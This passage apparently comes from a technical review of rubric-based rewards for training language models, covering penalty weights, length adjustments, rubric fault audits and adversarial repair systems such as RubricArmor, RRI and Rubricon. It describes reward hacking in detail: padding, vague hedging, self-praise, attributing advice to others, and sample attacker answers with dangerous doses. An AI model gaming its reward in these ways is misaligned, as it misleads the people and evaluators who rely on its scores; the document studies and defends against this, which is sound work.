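Suppose the −5 criterion in the rubric with weights 5, 3, 2 and −5 penalizes a dangerous dose. Without it, the rubric has no negative weight, so the normalized and net scores are the same.

| Answer | Either score, no penalty | Normalized score, with penalty | Net score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, meets the criteria worth 5 and 3 | 0.80 | 13/15 = 0.87 | 0.80 |
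| Dangerous, meets the same two | 0.80 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Dangerous, meets all three | 1.00 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 0 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the safe answer and its dangerous counterpart get the same score, so training favors neither. If the dangerous answer is also fuller and meets the criterion worth 2, it scores higher than the safe one. With the penalty, the safe answer scores higher than both dangerous versions.

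The two formulas rank unclipped answers the same way, so leaving the answer empty is no better a strategy under the normalized score, even though it earns 5/15. The choice of formula matters more to people reading the results, because it changes the size of the relative gain. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers both ways and found that training raised the net score from 0.212 to 0.308, a relative gain of 45%, and the normalized score from 0.474 to 0.539, a relative gain of 14%.

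A penalty also changes when it pays to guess. Suppose that a correct dose earns *a* points, any wrong dose costs *b* points, and leaving the dose out earns nothing. If the policy is right with probability *p*, stating a dose raises its expected score only when

**p × a > (1 − p) × b, which means p > b / (a + b).**

With no penalty, any guess is worth making. If a correct dose earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 5, the policy should state a dose only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty doubles to 10 points, the threshold rises to 67%, and a policy that would be right 60% of the time scores higher on average by leaving the dose out. Clipping the score at zero weakens this effect, because an answer already at zero can't lose more points.

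### Penalties for particular mistakes

The most direct remedy is to add the missing penalty to the task's rubric. Dai and colleagues tell their repair model to describe the mistake itself, as in "Recommends continuing metformin at an eGFR of 25". They automatically reject penalties that begin with words such as "Does not" or "Fails to", because judges tend to mark these as met when an answer is correct, and so deduct points from it. Mahmoud and colleagues' grading instructions include worked examples to prevent the same confusion.

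A policy can escape a specific penalty by making a slightly different mistake, such as recommending metformin at an eGFR of 28. It can also reword the advice. Dai and colleagues found answers that avoided penalties by attributing a recommendation to other clinicians, so "some specialists continue metformin at this level" might not be penalized. Or the policy can avoid the subject, though a positive criterion for the correct threshold discourages this because an answer that omits the threshold loses those points.

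Yang and colleagues' reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets, so they have to prevent errors without negative points. They fix the Paris example by adding a factual check, but the wording of such a check matters. An answer that just says "Paris" would fail the criterion "Places Paris in Europe", and the policy would learn to add geography that nobody asked for. The short answer would pass "Does not place Paris on the wrong continent", but an empty answer would pass too.

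Penalties for imagined faults can make a rubric worse. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that contained one, and the system revised its rubrics to address them. On a set of difficult chat questions, the revised rubrics scored the better answer higher 69.1% of the time, down from 74.7% for the original rubrics. The full method, which confirms each defect in an actual answer, reached 78.7%. The researchers suspect that the revisions for unconfirmed defects penalized valid answers. Across all nine test sets, however, these revisions did slightly better than no revision, at 71.7% compared with 70.1%.

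### Checking the whole answer

Dai and colleagues conclude that a reward needs both a list of criteria and a check that the whole answer is correct. Such a check could catch errors that nobody predicted, such as the misuse of market size or the misplaced diagnosis code.

Some of the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment already contained a check of this kind, but it didn't prevent the decline. Answers earned slightly more of the check's weight as training went on, rising from 36.2% to 39.1%, while the panel's rating for correctness fell by 0.85 points. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no check doesn't measure how many errors an answer contains. Most answers already failed the check before training, and an answer that fails it for one false statement loses no more points on it for adding four others.

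The check also carried only 3.6% of the total weight, about as much as one ordinary criterion out of 26. If a policy added ten doubtful claims and met two more criteria as a result, its score would rise even if one of the claims was false and made it fail the check.

Counting errors would penalize each additional mistake, but a policy can reduce the count by saying less. Scoring the share of claims that are true avoids that problem but lets a policy raise its score by adding easy true claims. Adding twenty obvious truths to an answer with three false claims out of ten would cut its error rate from 30% to 10% without removing a false claim. A stricter design would give any answer with a false statement a score of zero, but then a wrong date would be penalized as heavily as a fatal dose, and a good answer would score zero if the judge wrongly marked one statement false.

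All these designs favour statements too vague to be wrong, such as "treatment should be tailored to the patient". They also need a judge with knowledge of the subject or a way to look it up.

### Penalties that apply to every task

Some faults appear on many tasks, so a developer needs to anticipate them only once. In *AdvancedIF*, two criteria stopped one such fault, self-praise, and a developer could add a similar penalty for flattering the user.

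Self-praise is suitable to penalize because good answers rarely need it. Other suspicious features are harder to penalize fairly. In Wang and colleagues' medical tasks, good and poor answers used phrases such as "feel free" about equally often, so penalizing those phrases would have lowered the scores of both.

A policy can still replace an explicit claim with something that has the same effect on the judge. It might title its answer "Complete treatment plan" or end with a table that ticks off every part of the request. If the developer widens the penalty to cover these, the wider penalty may also deter an honest note about which parts the answer couldn't fulfil. Such general penalties also don't cover false content, so an answer that places Paris in Asia but contains no self-praise would not be penalized.

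### Charging for length

HealthBench Professional's length adjustment discourages padding but does not penalize errors. It subtracts 0.0147 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 7,000-character answer loses 0.147. For Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy, the adjustment would have subtracted about 0.11 for the growth in answer length, cancelling roughly four fifths of the 0.135 the policy gained on its rubrics. The longer answers would still have scored higher, although a policy trained with the penalty throughout would probably have learned to write differently.

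The length penalty discourages padding less when each criterion is worth more. In the four-weight rubric, meeting the criterion worth 2 adds 0.2 to the net score, which offsets the penalty for about 6,800 extra characters. In a rubric with 26 equal criteria, meeting one more offsets the penalty for only about 1,300. The penalty has almost no effect on short errors. A 60-character sentence recommending a dangerous dose lowers the score by less than 0.002.

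A policy can also exploit the length adjustment by writing too little. Below 2,000 characters the formula adds points, so an empty answer gains 0.059. Dai and colleagues avoid this in training by penalizing only text beyond 2,000 characters, but they keep the full formula for evaluation. The difference between their 27B model's raw and adjusted scores narrowed from 0.139 before training to 0.099 afterwards, which suggests its answers became shorter. Part of the change may instead reflect fewer negative scores, which the raw measure counts as zero.

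Past 2,000 characters, any text that earns no credit lowers the reward because of the length penalty. This discourages padding, but it also discourages a useful warning that the rubric's writer forgot to require. Without the penalty, the policy could include the warning without losing reward. Dai and colleagues report that their policies' exploits seldom withheld content, but their census was unlikely to detect this kind of omission. It counted only cases with a score gap of at least 0.15, and at this penalty rate an answer would have to be about 5,100 characters shorter to gain that much from length alone.

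## Checking a rubric by reading it and scoring sample answers

A developer can audit a rubric without writing any bad answers. A person or a model can read it against a list of known faults, or a judge can apply it to ordinary answers to see whether the better ones score higher.

### Reading a rubric against a list of faults

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight faults found in a set of 85 rubrics. The rubrics came from five sources, two written by people and three by models. Three experts reviewed them in four batches. They wrote free-form critiques of the first batch, and GPT-5.2 used these to propose an initial list of faults. The experts then labelled each batch with the current list, noted any faults it didn't cover and revised it together, until they agreed that it needed no new categories.

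| Group | Fault | Meaning | Experts' agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" or "professional" without saying what counts | 0.59 |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one item with no partial credit | 0.54 |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without giving the answer or a way to find it | 0.73 |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, or demands something the task doesn't call for | 0.57 |
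| Content validity | Missing criteria | Has no criterion for something the task requires | 0.69 |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | Lets an answer easily reach a top score without being any better | 0.74 |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Gives nearly equal scores to answers of different quality | 0.86 |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | Rewards or penalizes the same thing more than once | 0.70 |

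Reliability faults make grading inconsistent. Content validity faults mean the rubric measures the wrong thing or leaves something out. Consequential validity faults make the total score less useful even if each criterion is well written.

In a final round, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of labels. The reported average kappa is 0.64, but the eight values in the table average 0.68. The agreement rate for each fault was 80%, 86.7% or 93.3%, as would happen if three people labelled only ten rubrics, so the figures for individual faults are probably imprecise.

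Qi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 definitions and examples of the faults, asked it to find them, and compared its labels with experts' labels on 50 rubrics. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of faults it found.

| Fault | Human-written rubrics with it | Model-written rubrics with it | GPT-5.2's F1 | F1 from flagging every rubric |
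|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Low signal | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Redundant | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that the test set had the same mix of rubrics as the full set, whose percentages are consistent with 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics. On that assumption, GPT-5.2's best result, for subjective wording, is barely better than calling every rubric subjective. The higher scores for two of the reliability faults mostly reflect how common those faults are, although Qi and colleagues conclude that reliability faults are easier to detect. GPT-5.2 was more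 useful for finding rigid, missing, low-signal and redundant criteria.

GPT-5.2 correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics. The best other automated signal, how much models agreed when using the rubric to choose between answers, reached an F1 of 0.40. The test set probably contained only about four hackable rubrics, so neither figure is precise. Still, hackable rubrics should be hard to spot, because a reader has to imagine a poor answer that would get full marks, not just point to a vague word or a bundled requirement.

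RIFT has no separate category for a rubric's failure to penalize wrong or unsafe content, which is the largest category in Dai and colleagues' census. A reader could label this failure "missing criteria" if the task clearly implied the missing requirement, but otherwise only "hackable".

### Whether a flagged fault matters

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models apply RIFT to HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written and vetted by physicians. One model called 1.6% of the rubrics hackable, while another called 41.9% hackable. The models agreed little on which criteria or rubrics had a given fault, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. Agreement was much higher, at 0.74 to 0.88, when models graded answers against these criteria. Reliable grading is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably find faults in a rubric.

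By majority vote, the five models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid and 89.1% of the rubrics as missing a criterion. These rubrics average only about two criteria each, so a reader can nearly always think of another. Because the missing-criterion flag applies to about nine in ten rubrics, it doesn't help a developer decide which ones to fix.

Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether one fault, bundling, changes scores. They split the bundled criteria into separate ones and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for naming at least one of three warning signs. An answer that names one sign gets all 6, but if the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. If the original criterion required all three signs, splitting it would raise the score of an answer that names two from 0 to 4.

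When Dixit and Hosseini split the "at least one" criteria, the scores of all six models they compared fell by 2.4 to 4.5 points out of 100. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised the scores by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, it is unlikely that the judge had just become stricter or more lenient. The ranking of the models didn't change, but this is less reassuring for training, which compares answers to the same task. Under the "at least one" wording, an answer with one warning sign gets the same credit as an answer with all three, so training doesn't reward the policy for adding the other two. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physicians may have intended this.

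### Expert review

Experts can catch content errors that other readers would miss, such as a criterion that requires the full bicarbonate dose. Reviewing rubrics also takes much less time than writing them. At one minute per criterion, checking 20,000 rubrics of 26 criteria would take about 8,700 hours, while writing the tasks and rubrics at ProfBench's pace would take at least 200,000. Checking only a sample would take even less time, but it would only give an estimate of how common a fault is and would leave the other rubrics uncorrected. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics.

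The agreement figures for PRBench and ProfBench measure whether people apply a given criterion in the same way, not whether other experts would have chosen it. For example, two accountants could agree that an answer doesn't state the tax rate a criterion requires, even if that rate is out of date.

Experts also introduce faults. In Qi and colleagues' data, human-written rubrics were about three times as likely as model-written ones to be misaligned or rigid. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench didn't score highly under the benchmark's physician-written rubrics, so the researchers treated those answers as examples rather than ideal responses. Either the answers left out things that matter, or the rubrics require more than a good answer needs.

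Nor does expertise ensure that a reviewer looks for exploits, since even HealthBench's physicians wrote mainly about what a good answer should contain.

### The strong–weak edge

Scoring sample answers tests how a criterion works in practice instead of relying on a reader's opinion of it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, built such a test into a system called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A model first writes criteria from the task and eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. The system then discards duplicates and any criterion that favours answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from a stronger one, GPT-4o. It repeats these steps until it has rejected a set number of proposals.

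Tkachenko and colleagues turned the comparison between models into a number, the strong–weak edge:

**edge = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass**

They use five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge grades each answer three times. Suppose four of the GPT-5.1 answers and all three Llama answers meet a criterion every time, while the fifth GPT-5.1 answer never does. The criterion's edge is the GPT-5.1 pass rate minus the Llama pass rate, or 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20. Their system removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, so it would remove this one.

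One failed answer decided that result, and with so few answers, chance strongly affects the outcome. Suppose the stronger model meets a criterion 90% of the time and the weaker one 80%, so the true edge is +0.10. The chance that all three of the weaker model's answers pass is 51%, and the chance that at least one of the stronger model's five answers fails is 41%. The system would therefore wrongly remove the criterion about 21% of the time, even if the judge made no errors.

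A good criterion can also have a genuine negative edge. Shen and colleagues warn that their filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. For example, if the stronger model writes longer answers, a criterion that rewards brevity will have a negative edge, and removing it takes away a check on padding. They recommend switching the filter off in such cases, exempting certain kinds of criteria, or comparing several strong models.

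A positive edge doesn't show that a criterion is correct, because the stronger model may share the rubric writer's mistake. Suppose a rubric requires the full 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate. If all five stronger answers give the formula's result without adjusting it, and two of the three weaker ones get the arithmetic wrong, the dangerous criterion has an edge of +0.67.

The measured benefit of the edge is small. Tkachenko and colleagues generated five rubrics for each task and kept the one with the highest average edge, which raised agreement with expert rubrics only from 0.359 to 0.364, where 1 is perfect. Later pruning raised agreement from 0.395 to 0.408, but this step also removed criteria that a model rated too easy for weak answers to satisfy, so the edge's own contribution is unclear.

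*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts a policy's own answers into good, normal and bad, and favours criteria that score the three groups in that order. It uses no second model, but it sorts the answers by the rubric's own scores. If the rubric already overrates an exploit, answers that use it can be sorted as good and help to keep the criteria that overrate it.

### Agreement with people and with expert rubrics

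Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the answer people prefer gets the higher score. It can expose poor rubrics. In Shen and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric. Rubrics it wrote from the task alone lowered this to 42.9%, worse than guessing, while Shen and colleagues' refined rubrics raised it to 73.3%.

The measure is more useful for evaluating a method of writing rubrics than for evaluating an individual rubric. A developer with 20,000 training tasks rarely has labelled pairs of answers for each one, and if a task has only one pair, a rubric that scored answers at random would pass half the time.

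Measured agreement with people also depends on which pairs researchers count. Tkachenko and colleagues count only pairs whose two scores differ by more than 0.10, to avoid treating small differences in grading as preferences. Their rubrics then matched human choices 59.8% of the time on RubricBench, a deliberately difficult set. However, the rule excluded 1,681 of 3,441 comparisons, and different ones for each method they tested. The next-best method scored 59.3%, and the gap of 0.5 percentage points is well within the margin of error.

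Agreement between models can't replace these human choices. On two datasets in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting the clauses that model judges disagreed on left the judges agreeing less with people than rewriting other clauses did, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Another option is to compare a generated rubric with an expert's. Tkachenko and colleagues scored eight models' answers to each task under both and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no answers tie, it is

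**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)**

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings −1. Their rubrics averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for Shen and colleagues' method. With eight answers, 0.428 means that an answer's position typically differs by about two and a half places between the rankings.

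In the one direct comparison, the rubrics with higher agreement also led to better training results. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench tasks with rubrics from each method. Under the physicians' criteria, the policy trained on Tkachenko's rubrics scored 0.739, and the other policy scored 0.708. But this test could miss the kind of padding and false claims that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they judged answers without a rubric.

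### Why honest answers can't rule out an exploit

All these comparisons use answers from models that were not exploiting the rubric. Without its penalty for a dangerous dose, the four-weight rubric gives full marks to an answer that recommends one but meets the other three criteria. But if every sample answer recommends a safe dose and they differ only in how many of those three criteria they meet, the rubric can still rank them exactly as a doctor would and have perfect preference accuracy.

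Adding a weaker model's answers doesn't solve this, because its mistakes come from lack of ability, not from optimization against the rubric. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answers that weren't in the sample. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking only for proxies that correlate with true quality on the original policy's answers. A rubric can therefore score honest answers well and still be hacked later. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which edits to a rubric preserve a judge's performance on a benchmark but shift its preferences on other tasks.

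Optimizing a rubric for agreement with experts on honest answers can remove its protection against bad ones. In Tkachenko and colleagues' peanut example, the pruning step deleted criteria that penalized answers for presenting antihistamines as adequate treatment, for suggesting that the friend could safely stay at home, and for giving risky advice such as encouraging him to walk or run. A model had flagged these as criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. After pruning, the correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925. But an answer that said to call an ambulance and then walk the friend around until it arrived might no longer lose points for the advice to walk him around.

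## Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

Answers written in good faith rarely contain the faults that a policy could learn to exploit. An adversarial audit therefore has a model, the attacker, write answers that exploit the rubric on purpose. It runs in a loop:

1. The attacker reads the task and its rubric, then writes a bad answer that should score well.
2. The judge scores the answer against the rubric, as it would during training.
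3. A referee decides, without using the rubric, whether the answer really is bad.
4. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer scores lower.
5. The attacker tries again with the revised rubric.

For the bicarbonate question, an attacker could recommend 150 milliequivalents, show the calculation, explain why the first correction is partial and warn about overshooting. The attacker could then advise running the bicarbonate and calcium through the same drip, where they would form solid particles. No criterion covers this advice, so the answer would get full marks. A referee with medical knowledge would reject the answer, and the repair model could add a criterion that penalizes mixing the two, so the next attack would have to use a different mistake.

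Researchers attack software tests in a similar way, but Dai and colleagues point out that running the code shows whether those attacks succeeded. Judging an attack on a rubric usually requires another language model, which can be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose evidence can't support a definite answer, so a program can check whether the attacker claimed too much.

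Researchers can also attack a rubric to measure its gaps without repairing them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) used GPT-4o to write answers to 400 prompts. The answers were meant to satisfy a rubric while being poor in ways it didn't cover. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 0 to 10. The paper treats a high rating as a sign that the rubric had few gaps, since GPT-4o had struggled to satisfy it with anything worse.

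Three systems published in October 2026 use attacks to improve rubrics: RubricArmor, by Yang and colleagues; Recursive Reward Improvement (RRI), by Dai and colleagues; and Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues.

| | RubricArmor | RRI, before training | Rubricon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | Complete, with a serious defect | As empty as possible | Deliberately weak |
| When the attack counts | It gets full marks and a referee confirms the defect | An honest answer fails to beat it by 0.20 | A reviewer finds a defect that no criterion covers |
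| Test of the repair | The answer loses points and a reviewer approves | A new attack has a smaller lead | No direct test, but a later step prunes criteria |
| Rounds | Up to 7 | Up to 2 | 2 |

### What counts as a successful attack

RubricArmor's attacker submits a complete answer and a description of the answer's defect. The judge grades the answer against the rubric. If the answer misses a criterion, the attacker sees the judge's feedback and can revise the answer a limited number of times. Only an answer that meets every criterion goes to the referee, which sees the task, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the score. The referee decides whether the defect is present and does substantial harm. Leaving out an optional detail or taking another valid approach doesn't count.

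RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if a bad answer earns full marks. A successful attack is therefore clear evidence of a fault, but the rule misses exploits that score slightly lower. For example, if a bad answer meets four of five equally weighted criteria and an honest answer meets three, RubricArmor wouldn't count the attack, even though training would favour the bad answer by 0.8 to 0.6.

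RRI's attacker tries to score well with as little substance as possible. Its instructions tell it to withhold anything that takes medical knowledge and to invent nothing. It can restate the request, reuse the rubric's vocabulary, take the easiest option in a criterion that contains "or", and recommend consulting a specialist. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and the judge scores both:

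**lead = attacker's score − honest answer's score**

A rubric passes only if it scores the honest answer more than 0.20 above the attacker's. The nearly 99% that Dai and colleagues call hackable therefore include rubrics that score the two answers almost equally, and would include one that put the honest answer ahead by 0.15. Such close results may have been uncommon, however. In the main run with a 9B policy, RRI rewrote 2,796 tasks before training on them. Before the rewrite, the attacker's answer led by an average of 0.43 on these tasks, and the honest answer was ahead on only 0.1%.

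The attacker can outscore an honest answer that left out nothing important, because only the attacker has the rubric and can target the topics that earn points. If a criterion is "Mentions arrangements for follow-up", the attacker can add a sentence about follow-up, while the honest writer may have had no reason to discuss it. RRI also doesn't check at this stage whether the attacker followed its instructions, so if the attacker wrote a good answer by mistake, its lead would still count as a fault in the rubric.

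The attacker's instructions also limit which faults it can find. RRI's attacker must not invent facts, so it is poorly suited to finding rubrics that reward fabricated citations or fail to penalize false claims. Missing penalties were the largest category in the census of exploits from RRI's training runs. RubricArmor's attacker may make false or dangerous claims, such as the answer placing Paris in Asia. A developer worried about both loose wording and missing penalties would need both kinds of attack.

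### Deciding whether to keep a repair

RubricArmor accepts a revised rubric if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes. The reviewer checks that the new wording catches the confirmed defect and that the other valid criteria remain. Without this review, the repair model could lower the bad answer's score by adding a criterion that no answer would meet.

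In RubricArmor, a repair only has to lower the bad answer's score, and the bad answer is never compared with an honest one. If the repair adds a sixth criterion to a five-criterion rubric and the bad answer fails it, its score falls from 1.00 to 0.83. An honest answer that meets four of the six criteria scores 0.67, so training would still favour the bad answer.

When RRI adds criteria to an existing rubric, it makes this comparison by having the judge apply each proposed criterion to both the exploit and the better answer. RRI keeps a positive criterion only if the better answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a negative criterion only if the exploit commits the fault and the better answer doesn't. Suppose an exploit on the bicarbonate question advises a partial correction, another blood test and a call to a specialist for the dose, while the better answer recommends 150 milliequivalents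 and the same blood test. RRI would keep a positive criterion for stating the dose but reject one for recommending the blood test, because both answers recommend it.

| Proposed criterion | Exploit | Honest answer | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a first dose of about 150 milliequivalents (+5) | Not met | Met | Yes |
| Recommends another blood test after the first dose (+5) | Met | Met | No |
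| Leaves the dose to a specialist without giving a figure (−5) | Met | Not met | Yes |
| Recommends giving all 780 milliequivalents at once (−5) | Not met | Not met | No |

The last criterion would guard against a dangerous mistake, but RRI discards it because neither answer makes that mistake. This rule keeps penalties for imagined mistakes out of rubrics, but it also means that a criterion can't be added until a real answer makes the mistake. The rule also relies on the honest answer being right. If that answer had recommended 780 milliequivalents, RRI could have kept a positive criterion that required the dangerous dose.

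Adding one criterion to a rubric may not be enough to put the better answer ahead. The collarbone rubric had 19 positive points. The exploit earned all 19, for a score of 1.00, and the better answer earned about 9, for a score of 0.47. The repair added a criterion worth 6 points that only the better answer met. Leaving aside any length adjustment, the exploit now scores 19/25 = 0.76 and the better answer 15/25 = 0.60, so the exploit still leads by 0.16. The better answer would need three new criteria of this weight to lead by at least 0.20.

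The case of the 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, shows what a repair can correct. The exploit answer miscounted the stroke-risk score and recommended a reduced dose of the blood thinner apixaban. The standard rule allows the lower dose only if a patient meets at least two of three criteria, which cover age, weight and kidney function. This patient met the age criterion, but the task gave no weight or kidney results, so the answer had no basis for reducing the dose.

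Once the rubric checked both points, the policy's reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48. A wrong or overly narrow criterion would also lower the reward, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the rubric improved. The evidence is stronger here because a reader can check both corrections against the scoring and dosing rules. Repairs lowered the policies' average reward on the affected tasks from 0.71 to 0.55 in the 9B run and from 0.69 to 0.51 in the 27B run, but we can't tell from those averages how many of the new criteria were sound.

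Other recent systems learn from similar contrasts. *CARE* (2026) has a model compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. It first looks for reward hacking to patch, and adds criteria for other gaps only if it finds no hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies the idea to reward models trained on people's choices. A model looks for bad habits that the reward model favours and turns each into a penalty, with instructions to keep each penalty narrow enough that a good reply won't trigger it.

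### Criteria from deliberately weak answers

In Rubricon, the attack is one of several ways to add criteria. The system first picks the best of five draft rubrics, borrows useful criteria from the others, and checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the task. A model then writes deliberately weak answers whose faults the rubric may overlook. A reviewer sees only the task and one of these answers and lists the answer's defects. Another model call turns any defects the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Next, a model tries to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

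Rubricon acts on a defect whether or not the weak answer scores well, so it can catch exploits that earn less than full marks, but it may also add criteria for faults that would never have let a weak answer win. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely the rubrics agreed with expert rubrics after each step, averaged over four benchmarks.

| After this step | Agreement with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
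|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Borrowing from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Checking explicit requests | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Probing with weak answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Probing for omissions | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Second round of adding and pruning | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Within the first round, the weak answers brought the largest gain. This probably wasn't just because they added criteria, since borrowing about three from other drafts hadn't helped. Agreement rose by 0.054 on PRBench, but by only 0.011 to 0.023 on the other three benchmarks. A simpler method, merging all five drafts without any attack, also did fairly well. It raised agreement to 0.402, but the merged rubrics averaged 103 criteria and would take far more work to apply.

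Pruning can reverse some of the improvements gained from the attack. An empty answer satisfies any criterion that begins "Does not advise", so the criterion looks too easy and may be removed. The peanut rubric lost its protection against dangerous advice this way.

Rubricon's lead of about 0.03 in the HealthBench training comparison is better supported than the agreement figures for single benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.021 to 0.043, and regrading the same answers with two other judges gave gaps of 0.027 and 0.035. However, the interval doesn't cover variation between training runs, and the comparison tests the whole system rather than the attack alone.

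The researchers work at Handshake AI, a company that supplies expert data to AI developers and would benefit if developers followed their advice to have experts review every generated rubric. The researchers' examples of faulty criteria still support that advice.

### How much the attack adds

Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor on nine sets of answer pairs. Its rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the next-best method, which refines criteria by comparing strong answers, and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step. RubricArmor came first on seven of the nine sets. On JudgeBench, its rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, so longer lists don't explain the gain.

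Two ablations, each removing part of the method, suggest that the attack matters. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.80% when it wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The full method scored 4.3 points higher than the second version, but that version also lacked the referee, so part of the difference may come from confirming defects before repairing them.

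The size of the gain depended on the model that wrote and repaired the rubrics. The main results use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 11.5 points, the most of the five models tested. GPT-4.1 gained 3.2 points and GLM-5.1, which had started at 85.4%, gained 0.9. These tests use existing answer pairs, not new answers written to exploit the repaired rubrics. They show that attacks can improve a rubric's grading, but they don't measure how well the repaired rubric would resist another attack.

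The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 user requests, separately with each method's rubrics. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons (five measures for each policy), but many of the leads were small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, RubricArmor's length-controlled win rates beat the best rival's by 1.5, 1.3 and 0.3 points. If each of the 805 results were a simple win or loss, the standard error of one win rate would be about 1.5 points. The 15 comparisons also aren't independent, because some score the same answers with and without a correction for length or style.

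Both of RubricArmor's losses came before such a correction, and it led afterward. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because long and heavily formatted answers are common exploits. They found further support on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations not used in training. RubricArmor's policies had the highest average score there for all three models, but the highest accuracy for only one.

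RRI's ablation suggests a smaller role for the attack. Its 9B versions scored as follows on HealthBench Professional, where 1 is full marks:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.329 |
| Trained, with fixed instructions for writing tasks and rubrics | 0.424 |
| Trained, with instructions that evolve, no attacker | 0.506 |
| Trained, with evolving instructions and the attacker | 0.533 |

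Another model reads the training results and rewrites the instructions for new tasks and rubrics. This rewriting accounts for 0.082 of the 0.109 improvement over fixed instructions, and the attacker adds the remaining 0.027. Even without the attacker, the method scored slightly higher than Dai and colleagues' implementations of three rival methods, the best of which scored 0.502.

A difference of 0.027 is modest when each score comes from one training run. Most of the gain came from the benchmark's difficult tasks, where a better rubric should help most because they ask for specific interpretations, thresholds or contraindications. Adding the attacker raised the score on these tasks from 0.370 to 0.427. Judging by the overall scores, performance on the typical tasks hardly changed.

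At 9B, nearly all of the whole system's gain over fixed instructions came from writing tasks such as discharge summaries and referral letters, where the score rose from 0.199 to 0.590. Dai and colleagues suggest that rubrics for such documents tend to reward the expected form, and that repairs make them reward the content. In the 27B run, though, consultation, research and writing tasks contributed about equally, so this explains only part of the gain.

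The two ablations give different results partly because they measure different things. RubricArmor's ablation measures how well a rubric ranks existing answers, starting from a rubric that nobody has tried to improve. RRI's measures how good a policy becomes, and compares the attacker with a system that already improves its rubrics by other means. For a developer who already revises rubrics during training, RRI's figure better indicates how much an attacker would add.

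### Exploits that remain after repair

Neither system shows that a repaired rubric is free of exploits. RubricArmor stops after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision, which happened for more than half the tasks. If a rubric still had an exploit and each round had a 30% chance of finding it, all three rounds would miss it 34% of the time.

RRI's repairs before training cut the attacker's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01 on the 2,796 rewritten tasks, so a nearly empty answer still scored about as well as an honest one. The honest answer led on a third of the tasks, but it had the required lead of 0.20 on only 22%. RRI still trained on all of them. Dai and colleagues argue that admitting only the rubrics that passed would have discarded nearly four fifths of the repaired tasks, even though each was better than its first version.

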